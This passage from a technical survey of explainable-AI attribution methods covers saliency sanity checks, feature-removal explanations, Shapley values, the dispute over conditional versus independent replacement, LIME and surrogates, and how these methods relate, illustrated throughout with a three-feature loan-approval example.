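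In the main reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but argue that the choice of images distorted the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the maps for a trained and a random network could both reasonably highlight it, and their similarity would not show a fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map is known and a random network should not produce it. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso when the network was trained, but highlighted both halves when it was random.

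So guided backpropagation can reflect what a model has learned, at least on tasks like these. The reply covers only these two methods, relies largely on example maps, and doesn't undo the failure on ordinary photographs. It does show that whether a method passes the test depends on the task, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods.

Recent results show that a taxonomy can't treat passing the sanity checks as a fixed property of a method. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, Grad-CAM's correlation with the original map dropped to 0.39 as soon as the classifier layer was randomized. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, stayed at 0.75 and rose to 0.81 after the next randomization step. It fell below 0.35 only when earlier layers were randomized too. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had seen SmoothGrad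 maps change substantially when they shuffled the labels. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting weather and climate models, Integrated Gradients did fairly well despite its poor reputation on such tests.

Researchers still use the first test, though with more reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites published criticism of randomising from the output backwards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea beyond heatmaps, proposing to compare any finding about a trained network's internals with what the same analysis finds in a randomised one. For one common technique, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

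### Is a heatmap a different type from a list of scores?

Guidotti and colleagues divide these methods among three of their eight explanators. Their summary table lists LIME under feature importance, Grad-CAM under salient masks and Integrated Gradients under sensitivity analysis, although all three assign numbers to parts of an input to explain one prediction. The survey also puts an early gradient method from 2010 under sensitivity analysis. The division roughly follows the two senses of "saliency", since a salient mask is a kind of picture and sensitivity analysis is a technique, but a gradient drawn over a photograph fits both descriptions.

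Nauta and colleagues avoid this by separating feature importance, heatmaps and localization only by the shape of the output, so a method's type can change with its data and settings. They give relevance propagation as an example of a heatmap, but on the loan application it would produce feature importance. If the lender reported only the features with a score above 1/2, the Integrated Gradients list would become a localization that marks only the clean record. Highlighted text is a borderline case because a sentence is a single row of words, but most people would call the result a heatmap.

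The argument for classifying saliency maps and feature scores as a single type is that both contain the same numbers. Anyone who has the scores and the pixel positions can turn the list into the picture and back. Both formats therefore share mathematical properties such as completeness, as well as any errors in the scores. If two reviewers labeled the list and the picture differently, a reader might think that two methods had confirmed each other when only one had been used.

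The argument for treating saliency maps and feature scores as two types is that people can't use them in the same way. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores, too many to read as a list, but anyone can see a bright patch over a tumour. The two may also need different tests, which is why Nauta and colleagues separate them. The sanity checks provide some evidence that the display matters. The bird stayed recognisable in the Integrated Gradients maps even when the signed scores were no longer related to the original ones, so the picture was misleading in a way that the numbers would not have been. Many displays also lose information by showing absolute values, which makes evidence for and against the prediction look alike. Rescaling the colours hides the fact that the scores add up to the change in output.

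When comparing methods, it makes more sense to treat saliency maps and feature scores as a single type, since otherwise relevance propagation would need one entry for images and another for tables. Studies of users must also consider how the attribution is displayed. A taxonomy can serve both purposes by recording the attribution and its format separately. It is harder to determine whether two attributions measure the same thing, and readers can't tell this from either a list of scores or a saliency map.

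### Five choices in place of family names

Each of the five choices in Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy can change the result for the approved applicant, even though the model stays the same.

| Choice | What it settles | Two options for the loan model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | What the method compares the input with | All zeros, or halfway (1/2 for each feature) | Integrated Gradients: 1/6, 2/3, 1/6, or 1/12, 11/24, 1/12 |
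| Path | The route from the reference to the input | A straight line from zero, or raising B first, then A, then C | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6, or 1, 0, 0 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs the method tries | One change at a time, or all eight kinds of applicant equally | Weights of a linear surrogate: 0, 1, 0, or 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 |
| Conservation rule | What total the scores must preserve | The output itself, or its difference from the halfway reference | Total: 1, or 5/8 |
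| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Setting A and C to 0, or averaging over all their combinations | Output with only B known: 0, or 3/4 |

The choice of path makes the most difference. Both routes start and end at the same points, and both sets of scores add up to 1. On the second route, the clean record rises first and scores 0 because it doesn't yet lead to an approval. Income rises next and scores 1 because it brings the approval. Employment then scores 0 because the loan is already approved. An applicant who saw only these scores couldn't tell that a past default would have led to a refusal.

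Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Otherwise, it may reflect only the difference in choices. Describing methods by these choices is more informative than using family names, since the name "Integrated Gradients" doesn't specify which reference someone chose.

The scheme doesn't entirely replace the old families. The survey still has chapters on Shapley, path-based, gradient and perturbation methods, and its definition of the space in which methods can differ includes every choice except the conservation rule. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM don't appear among its examples for any of the five choices. The gradient's absence is understandable because it has no reference, path or total to preserve, but the oldest saliency technique is therefore still easiest to identify by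 name.

Whether to take absolute values is another choice that the five don't cover. Adebayo and colleagues define SmoothGrad as an average of signed gradients, whereas Sarpong and Commey's formula takes absolute values first. For the approved applicant, small random noise leaves the signed average for income at 0, because the positive and negative values cancel. Averaging absolute values instead gives income a positive score. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report whether they used absolute values, but treat this as part of the display.

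The value function applies most directly to methods that use no gradients. These methods require the model's output with some features missing, but a trained model normally has no way to leave a feature blank. Sarpong and Commey think that choosing what replaces the missing features is often the most consequential decision in attributions based on Shapley values.

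## Explanations that work by removing features

A lender who wants to know how much a clean repayment record counted can run the model without that feature and see what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this idea behind 26 existing explanation methods, including several that seemed to have little in common. They define removal-based explanations as those that quantify the impact of removing groups of features from a model. Three choices specify each method:

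- Removal rule: what the model receives in place of the missing features, such as zeros or values drawn from the data.
- Model behaviour: which quantity the method measures, such as the output for one input or the error over a whole dataset.
- Summary: how the method condenses the effects of many removals into something readable, such as one score per feature.

Let N be the set of all features and S the features that the model keeps. The removal rule extends the model f to a function F(x_S), which gives an output for any selection S of the features of an input x. F must agree with f when no features are missing (S = N), and it must not depend on the values of the removed features. The choice of behaviour then assigns a number u(S) to every selection. The number of selections doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to more than a billion for thirty. The summary reduces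 these numbers to a list of scores or a subset of important features.

The 26 methods use fourteen removal rules between them. Some rules insert a fixed value, such as a grey pixel, or blur part of an image. Others average the model's output over many possible values, or use a generative model to fill in the missing values. A few methods train a new model for every selection of features, so they no longer explain one fixed model. The methods also explain six different model behaviours and use eight ways of summarising the results. Covert and colleagues treat the three choices as independent, which gives 672 possible combinations. In a shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), they arrange the existing methods in a grid and describe every empty position as a viable new method.

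The table shows six of the existing ones.

| Method | Removal rule | Behaviour | Summary | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Output for one input | Remove one feature or patch at a time | Local scores |
| SHAP | Average over the missing features | Output for one input | Shapley value | Local scores |
| Permutation tests | Values from other rows of the data | Error over the dataset | Remove one feature at a time | Global scores |
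| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurring | Output for one input | Small subset whose removal lowers the output | Local subset |
| L2X | A second model trained to cope with gaps | Difference from the full output, for one input | Subset of fixed size that best preserves the output | Local subset |
| SAGE | Average over the missing features | Error over the dataset | Shapley value | Global scores |

Changing a single choice can turn a local method into a global one. SHAP and SAGE can use the same removal rule and summary, but SHAP divides one prediction among the features, while SAGE divides the model's performance on the whole dataset. Occlusion and permutation tests both remove one feature at a time. Occlusion blanks out part of one image, whereas a permutation test (the procedure behind permutation importance) shuffles a column across the whole dataset.

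Some methods in this class score features, and others select a subset of them. The full list by Covert and colleagues has 29 rows, because it gives some variants their own row. Eight rows are global methods and eight select subsets, but no row does both. Covert and colleagues point out that ordinary feature selection does both, since it chooses the few features that best predict the outcome over a whole dataset, but people don't usually regard it as a way to explain a model.

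### One removal rule, several summaries

The loan applicant has a high income (A), no past default (B) and long employment (C), and the lender removes a feature by setting it to 0. The model approves the loan if and only if B and at least one of A and C remain. F is therefore 1 for the selections {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for the other five.

The simplest approach is to remove one feature at a time and compare the output with the full output. As in the earlier removal test, only removing B changes the decision, so A, B and C score 0, 1 and 0. These scores would be more misleading if the lender's only requirement were A or C. Both features would then score 0, although removing them together would turn the approval into a refusal.

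The Shapley value avoids this by considering groups. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, each gets credit for the change on joining, and the Shapley value averages this credit over all possible orders. For features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [u(S and i) − u(S)]

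Here d is the number of features, and |S| is the number that joined before feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In each of the six orders for the applicant, the output rises from 0 to 1 when one of the features joins.

| Order | Feature that brings the approval |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | B |
| B, A, C | A |
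| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | B |
| C, B, A | B |

Adding B produces the approval in four of the six orders, and adding A or C does so in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A and C. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores with a reference of all zeros.

Researchers often justify the Shapley value by its mathematical properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. Two features that always contribute equally get equal scores, and a feature that never contributes gets 0. When two games are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two games. No other scoring method has all four properties. The main drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation generally needs u(S) for every selection, while removing one feature at a time needs only one extra selection per feature.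 Most programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of selections.

The same eight values of F can produce quite different explanations:

| Summary | Result for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full set | 0, 1, 0 |
| Add one feature to the empty set | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average output over the selections that include the feature | 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value: average contribution over selections instead of orders | 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 |
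| Shapley value | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Smallest subset that keeps the approval | {A, B} or {B, C} |
| Smallest subset whose removal causes a refusal | {B} |

RISE, a method for images, uses the average output over selections as its summary. These scores aren't contributions, because even a feature that the model ignores can get a positive score. If the application had a fourth feature like that, it would score 3/8, the average output over all selections. The Banzhaf value would give it 0, but the Banzhaf scores add up to 5/4 for an output of 1, so they can't be shares of the output.

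The last two rows differ because one kind of method selects features whose removal would overturn the decision, while the other selects features that preserve it when kept. A method such as Meaningful Perturbations is the first kind and would select the clean record alone. L2X is the second kind. If set to select two features, it could return either pair, and the applicant wouldn't learn that the other pair was just as good. Covert and colleagues warn of a similar problem with correlated features, where a selection method may pick one and leave out the rest.

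*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets as equally valid standards for a true explanation. Shapley values average a feature's importance over altered versions of the input, while a minimal sufficient subset contains features that are enough to produce this particular decision. For example, high income and a clean record guarantee approval whatever the applicant's employment, but the Shapley values of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 don't show this.

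### Replacing zeros with averages

Setting income to 0 tells the lender's model that the applicant has a low income, which is different from telling it nothing. Many methods try to represent missing information by averaging over the values that the feature might have had. Suppose the three features are independent and each is 1 with probability 1/2. The average outputs are then:

| Features kept | Average output |
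|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| A only | 1/2 |
| B only | 3/4 |
| C only | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1/2 |
| B and C | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

For example, if nothing is known, the chance of a clean record is 1/2 and the chance of at least one of the other two qualifications is 3/4, so the chance of both is 3/8.

B joins first in a third of the orders and raises the average from 3/8 to 3/4. In another third, it joins after either A or C and raises the average from 1/2 to 1. In the remaining third it joins last, again raising the average from 1/2 to 1. Its Shapley value is

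1/3 · 3/8 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 11/24

A also joins first in a third of the orders, but raises the average only from 3/8 to 1/2. In a sixth of the orders it joins after B alone and raises the average from 3/4 to 1. It adds nothing after C alone or when it joins last. Its Shapley value is

1/3 · 1/8 + 1/6 · 1/4 = 1/12

C gets the same score by symmetry. The scores 1/12, 11/24 and 1/12 add up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant's approval and the average output of 3/8. The change also alters the relative sizes of the scores. With zeros, the clean record counted four times as much as income, and now it counts five and a half times as much.

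The lender could also keep drawing replacement values from the data but measure how often the model is wrong across all applicants. Suppose the model's decisions are always correct and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Shuffling either the income or the employment column then makes the model wrong for 1/8 of applicants, while shuffling the repayment column makes it wrong for 3/8. Income therefore matters globally, even though removing it alone makes no difference for this applicant.

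### The dispute over removal rules

Real features are rarely independent. For example, people with high incomes may be more likely to have long employment histories. There are two ways to average over a missing employment history. Conditional averaging uses only histories that fit the features the model keeps, such as the high income. Independent replacement draws a history from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's income. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only if the features are mutually independent, as they are in the loan example.

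Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so they approximated them with independent replacement. Some researchers then looked for better approximations. Others argued that independent replacement was the right rule to begin with.

A small example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a lender's model outputs B, which is 1 if the applicant has a clean record. The database also contains D, an exact copy of B that the model ignores. Half of all applicants have a clean record, including the applicant in question, so for this applicant B = D = 1.

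| Features kept | Conditional averaging | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| D only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional averaging, D gives the same information as B. Whichever feature joins first raises the output by 1/2, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/4. Under independent replacement, D never changes the output, so B gets 1/2 and D gets 0.

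#### The case for independent replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example like this to argue that conditional averaging is the wrong rule. They rely on the distinction in causal theory between observing a value and setting it. Anyone who observes that D is 1 learns that the repayment record is clean. But if a clerk types 1 into the field for D, the field for B stays as it was, and so does the model's output. An explanation of the model should say how its output responds when somebody sets its inputs. For the features that nobody sets, this means averaging over their usual joint distribution without conditioning on the rest:

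F(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the outside world. High income might lead to long employment or the reverse, but either way the input fields cause the output. Janzing and colleagues therefore oppose attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional averages. They mention that the SHAP software for tree models had already switched to the rule they favour.

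*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects to conditional averaging for a related reason. The Shapley value guarantees a score of 0 to a feature that contributes nothing to u, but the user cares about features that contribute nothing to the model f. Under conditional averaging, a feature can contribute to u without contributing to f. For example, D has no effect on the model, yet it changes the conditional average from 1/2 to 1. The guarantee still holds for u, but it does not ensure that a feature the model ignores scores 0, as people expect.

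Sundararajan and Najmi tested conditional averaging on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten available features, but the method also gave non-zero scores to the seven unused ones. They worry about fairness, because a developer might deliberately keep a sensitive feature out of a model and the explanation could still suggest that the model relied on it.

Conditional averages also cause problems when data is sparse. The most direct way to compute one is to average the model's output over the rows that match the applicant on the features kept. If nobody else shares the applicant's exact income or any other feature value, any single feature identifies the applicant. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders of adding features gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Treating similar values as equal helps,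 but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide how similar the values should be.

Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, takes the missing values from a single reference input. The first calculation for the loan applicant used this method, with all zeros as the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a list of properties, including a score of 0 for features the model doesn't use and scores that don't depend on the unit of measurement. The user still has to choose a reference, which they see as both extra work and an opportunity. For a refused applicant, the lender could choose a reference of the same age, so that only features the applicant could change receive credit.

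#### The case for conditional averaging

Independent replacement has the opposite problem, because it runs the model on inputs that can't exist. In the example with the copied column, these are applicants whose record is clean according to B but not according to D. This does no harm to a model that ignores D, but a complicated model might do almost anything with inputs unlike its training data. Baseline Shapley has this problem too. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that it is likely to construct more unrealistic inputs than Integrated Gradients, such as photographs with some pixels replaced by black ones.

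Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this matters. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all the features followed a common pattern, and in the other 1%, the first five features broke it. They trained a model that identified the unusual cases with perfect accuracy, then checked whether the five highest Shapley values belonged to the five features that broke the pattern. Independent replacement failed this check for about a quarter of the unusual cases when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional averaging failed far less often. Independent replacement did worse because it combined values from different cases, which often produced new unusual cases that distorted the averages.

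The result doesn't settle which features the model used to detect the unusual cases, even though Frye and colleagues knew how they had generated those cases. A model could reach perfect accuracy while relying more on some of the five features than on others. The test does show that independent replacement can make the model respond mostly to cases that the replacement created.

In their other main experiment, which concerns fairness, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, so it presumably still treated men and women much as before. The score for sex nevertheless fell to zero under independent replacement. Conditional averaging gave similar explanations for the two networks,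 because the new one could still get much of the same information from other features.

Suppose the lender changes the model to output D instead of B. Because one column copies the other, every real applicant gets the same decision as before. Independent replacement moves the whole 1/2 from B to D, while conditional averaging still gives each column 1/4. If B were a protected characteristic and D a perfect stand-in for it, independent replacement would make the new model appear not to discriminate.

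#### Two questions about the same model

Conditional averaging can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi agree with Frye and colleagues on this, and both groups are concerned about sensitive features, but they disagree about whether the credit is an error. Sundararajan and Najmi want to avoid reporting that a model uses a feature when it doesn't, whereas Frye and colleagues want to detect when a model gets the same information from other features. The credit is an error if the user wants to know which inputs the computation responds to, but it is what they need if they want to know which information the decisions reflect.

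Frye and colleagues provide some evidence for the second interpretation. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of ten features from data on drug use, and calculated how much each feature improved the predictions. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model. Conditional averaging can therefore show which features are informative about the outcome, at least when the model is accurate.

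Covert and colleagues also favour conditional averaging in general. They prove that, if the model's outputs are read as probabilities, it is the only rule that fits both the laws of probability and the actual distribution of the data. But they accept that it may make features the model doesn't use appear important, and they suggest independent replacement or similar rules for users who want to know how the model calculates its predictions. This seems the most sensible position, because an auditor looking for discrimination and an engineer looking for a faulty input need different rules.

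Conditional averages usually have to be estimated by a second model that has learned how the features relate, and its mistakes become part of the explanation. Conditional averaging can also mislead when features are removed one at a time. If the lender removes B and D this way, both score 0 because each can be inferred from the other. The explanation would then make it seem that no feature mattered, even though the decision depended entirely on the repayment record.

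### Subtracting a fact in thought

Covert and colleagues looked to psychology and philosophy to explain why so many researchers had developed methods that remove features. Psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for imagining an event without one of its elements, such as a car accident without the rain. John Stuart Mill described a similar principle, the method of difference, in the nineteenth century. Under this principle, if an effect occurs in only one of two situations that differ in a single respect, that difference is a cause of the effect or part of a cause.

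Mill's method corresponds most closely to removing one feature at a time, and both can miss a feature's effect when another feature is enough to produce the same decision. The loan model approves the applicant with or without a high income, so a single comparison shows no effect of income. The Shapley value also takes into account cases where employment is already missing, and in those cases removing income does change the decision.

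Psychology may also be relevant to the choice of removal rule. Covert and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, which holds that people judge what is normal by recalling or imagining alternatives, much like averaging over possible values. They also cite research by Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people mentally undo a bad outcome. People tend to remove something surprising from the story and seldom add something unlikely. Covert and colleagues see this as support for conditional averaging, which gives more weight to plausible alternatives, though they admit that their review of the psychology was far from comprehensive. This evidence doesn't answer the objection from Janzing and colleagues, because it can help predict what people will find natural but can't establish whether a model uses a particular feature.

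Counterfactual explanations differ from feature removal because they change information instead of withholding it. The two can coincide in a model as simple as the lender's. Setting B to 0 removes the clean record, and it also describes an applicant with a past default who would be refused. Removing B by averaging gives a result over many applicants that doesn't describe any one of them.

### Whether removal is a type of explanation

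Covert and colleagues leave out methods that pass signals back through a network and models that are understandable by design. Gradient methods are also outside the class because they don't remove features. The boundary depends on how a method defines importance, so two methods can fall on opposite sides of it even when they give the same scores.

Some methods in the class don't fully remove features. A blurred photograph still shows where the mountains are, so the output still depends on the features that were supposed to be missing. LIME has a similar problem with tables, because it replaces a removed category with a different one, which for a yes-or-no feature is always the opposite value. If two applicants both have clean records and short employment but only one has a high income, the model should treat them alike once income is removed. LIME's rule instead gives the high-income applicant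 a low income and the other a high one, so the model refuses the former and approves the latter. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that blurring and LIME's rule break their definition of removal, but keep these methods in the class.

Feature-removal methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Occlusion works with any model that gives outputs, whereas TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, uses the branches inside the model. INVASE explains a model that has learned to handle missing features during training. The class therefore includes both model-agnostic and model-specific methods, as well as local and global ones.

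The framework supports treating removal as a mechanism behind several types of explanation. An applicant who received the scores 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 couldn't tell whether they came from removing features or from Integrated Gradients, and removal can also produce the subset {B} instead of scores. Researchers also remove things other than features, including training examples and internal parts of a network.

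The word "mechanism" can mislead here, because Covert and colleagues classify methods by what they aim to calculate and often ignore how the program calculates it. TreeSHAP uses a shortcut through the tree, and L2X trains a network that selects features in a single step, so neither has to remove features one group at a time for each explanation. Like occlusion, though, both define importance as the effect of removing features.

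## Where surrogate, gradient and removal methods coincide

LIME is on the list of removal-based methods by Covert and colleagues, but many reviewers call it a surrogate method, and what its users usually see is a set of feature scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain single predictions of any classifier. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. The model itself may use less readable features.
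2. Make many copies of the input with some of the parts masked. In a photograph, masked patches turn grey.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the output from the parts that are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, the program looks for the linear model g that minimises

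Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a masked copy, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it keeps. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The user chooses the maximum number of parts in the explanation, and the program selects that many before it calculates the final coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME can't explain every model's decisions. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no choice of patches can explain the label,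 because the colour isn't in any particular patch. LIME can also be slow, taking about ten minutes to produce an explanation for a large image network, compared with under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

The loan model has only three features, so there are eight masked copies, counting the original. If masking sets a feature to 0 and all eight copies have the same weight, the best linear fit is

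approve ≈ −1/4 + A/4 + 3B/4 + C/4

The scores for high income (A), no past default (B) and long employment (C) are therefore 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4. Each is the average output of the four copies that keep the feature minus the average of the four that don't. The fit accounts for 73% of the variation in the eight outputs. If a copy's weight is instead multiplied by 1/3 for each masked feature, the scores become 3/16, 15/16 and 3/16. A user who asked for only one feature would get B and learn nothing about income or employment.

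### One method with several correct labels

Speith compares how five taxonomies classify LIME. Angelov and colleagues call it a surrogate model, as do Samek and Müller (2019) in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Belle and Papantonis use the term "explanation by simplification", which means the same thing. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) class it as a perturbation-based feature importance method in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, and Vilone and Longo list its output format as mixed. Guidotti and colleagues had put it under feature importance, and Covert and colleagues describe it as a feature removal method that uses an additive model as its summary.

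These labels refer to different steps.

| What LIME does | Label | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Masks parts of the input and runs the model | Perturbation-based; removal-based | McDermid and colleagues; Covert and colleagues |
| Fits a simple model to the outputs | Surrogate; simplification; additive model | Angelov and colleagues, Samek and Müller; Belle and Papantonis; Covert and colleagues |
| Reports the coefficients | Feature importance | Guidotti and colleagues; McDermid and colleagues |
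| Shows them as bars, highlighted words or image patches | Mixed format | Vilone and Longo |

All of the labels are correct, and they conflict only in a scheme that allows only one label per method. McDermid and colleagues apply three of them to LIME within a few lines, discussing it under feature importance, calling it perturbation-based and explaining that it approximates the complex model with an interpretable one.

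Some of these labels depend on which simple model LIME uses, though. The general definition by Ribeiro and colleagues also allows a decision tree or a list of rules. With either, LIME would still be a surrogate method based on perturbation, but it would have no coefficients to report.

### Surrogates as a class

As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) explains, training a surrogate requires only the original model's inputs and outputs, but the user then learns from the surrogate's parts, such as its coefficients or branches. Surrogate methods differ in which model they target, how they sample data and what kind of simple model they fit.

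Surrogates also differ in how much of the original model they are meant to imitate. LIME's surrogate is local, meaning it imitates the model only near a single prediction. To give users a global view without fitting a global surrogate, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, which selects a varied set of predictions and shows the explanation of each.

A surrogate makes predictions, so anyone can check how well it imitates the original model. The equal-weight fit predicts exactly 1 for the approved applicant, but 1/2 for someone with only a clean record, whom the lender would refuse. A user who receives only the three coefficients can't see this error. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's accuracy on the masked copies and reporting it with the explanation.

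### Other scores from the same fit

Covert and colleagues show that LIME's linear fit can reproduce the scores of several other removal methods if the weights on the feature subsets change. The fit must include every possible subset, with no limit or penalty on the coefficients.

| Weights | Scores for A, B, C | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all selections | 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 | Banzhaf value |
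| Only the full input and those with one feature removed | 0, 1, 0 | Removing one feature at a time |
| Only the empty input and those with one feature present | 0, 0, 0 | Adding one feature at a time |
| Shapley weights | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | Shapley value |

The Shapley weight of a selection S, out of d features, is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of selections of that size. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty selection, so the surrogate has to be exact for both. In the loan example, the intercept must be 0 and the three coefficients must add up to 1. The other six selections each have a weight of 1/3. A and C play the same role in the rule, so if B's coefficient is b, theirs are (1 − b)/2 each. The squared errors then add up to b² + 2(1 − b)², which is smallest when b = 2/3.

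KernelSHAP, a program for estimating Shapley values, performs this fit on a sample of selections. It differs from LIME mainly in its weights, but none of the taxonomies in Speith's comparison lists SHAP as a surrogate method.

The Shapley weights are also an odd choice for a local surrogate. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, whereas the Shapley weights are also high for copies with almost everything masked. With ten features, a selection that keeps one has the same weight as a selection that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of a selection that keeps five.

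Removing one feature at a time corresponds to fitting a linear model to four inputs, which gives the surrogate "approve = B". Occlusion is therefore a surrogate method in this sense, although its users don't look at a fitted model. If the term "surrogate" covers every method whose scores could have come from a linear fit, readers can learn little from it about how any of those methods works.

### Why the gradient scores match in the loan example

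Two gradient methods gave the same scores as removal methods for the approved applicant. The plain gradient matched removing one feature at a time (0, 1, 0), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline matched the Shapley values (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

The reason is the choice of function between the possible inputs, f = b(a + c − ac), which treats a, b and c as independent probabilities. Suppose a removal method keeps each of the applicant's features with probability p. The gradient of f at the point (p, p, p) is then the difference that each feature makes, on average, to the chance of approval:

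A: p(1 − p), B: 2p − p², C: p(1 − p)

If p is the probability of keeping each feature, then at p = 1 all the other features are present, so the gradient equals the effect of removing one feature. At p = 1/2, all selections of features are equally likely, and the gradient equals the Banzhaf value. At p = 3/4, it equals the feature's coefficient in a LIME fit where each masked feature multiplies a sample's weight by 1/3.

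Integrated Gradients averages these gradients over all values of p from 0 to 1, which gives the Shapley value. Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When a feature arrives at time p, each of the others is already present with probability p, so the arriving feature's expected contribution is its gradient at (p, p, p). Random arrival times also put the features in a random order, and a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over such orders. The game theorist Guillermo Owen published this connection in 1972.

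The match depends on the function being linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, and on the removal rule corresponding to the reference input. If the lender averages over missing features instead of setting them to 0, the matching reference input is 1/2 for each feature, and both methods give 1/12, 11/24 and 1/12.

The function b²(a + c − ac) does not meet the first condition. It makes the same eight decisions, so removal with zeros gives the same scores, but the scores from both gradient methods change. Training doesn't make an image network linear in each pixel, so there is no reason to expect the two kinds of method to agree on a photograph.

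### SmoothGrad and a version of LIME

In 2021, Sushant Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous features converge to the same scores as the number of samples grows, even if the model being explained isn't linear. This version of LIME adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the input instead of masking parts of it, runs the model and fits a linear model to the outputs. SmoothGrad adds the same noise but averages the gradients.

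The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of the noise and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. When the noise is Gaussian, this equals the average gradient, so the two methods agree. For example, if the model is x³, the input is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/2, both methods give 3.75, although the plain gradient at that point is 3. If the noise is instead either +1/2 or −1/2, with equal probability, the average gradient is still 3.75, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 3.25.

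The equivalence depends on the noise, so it doesn't extend to ordinary LIME, which masks words or patches instead of adding noise. It also fails for the form of SmoothGrad that takes absolute values before averaging, since a linear fit can have negative coefficients.

In 2019, Samek and Müller discussed SmoothGrad alongside LIME in their section on surrogates because both methods sample the neighbourhood of the input. They also mentioned SmoothGrad among the gradient methods, so it belongs to two categories in their taxonomy.

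### Local function approximation

Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju extended this idea in 2022 to eight methods: LIME, its continuous version, KernelSHAP, occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. In their framework, each method fits a linear model to the original model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they define the neighbourhood and in what the linear model has to match.

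LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion mask features and fit a linear model to the original model's outputs. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input and fits a linear model to the original model's gradients. Integrated Gradients also fits gradients, but it uses copies of the input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the constant with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so the best fit is the average gradient along the line from zero to the input, which gives the Integrated Gradients formula. This derivation covers only a reference of zero, though users can shift the features so that another reference becomes zero.

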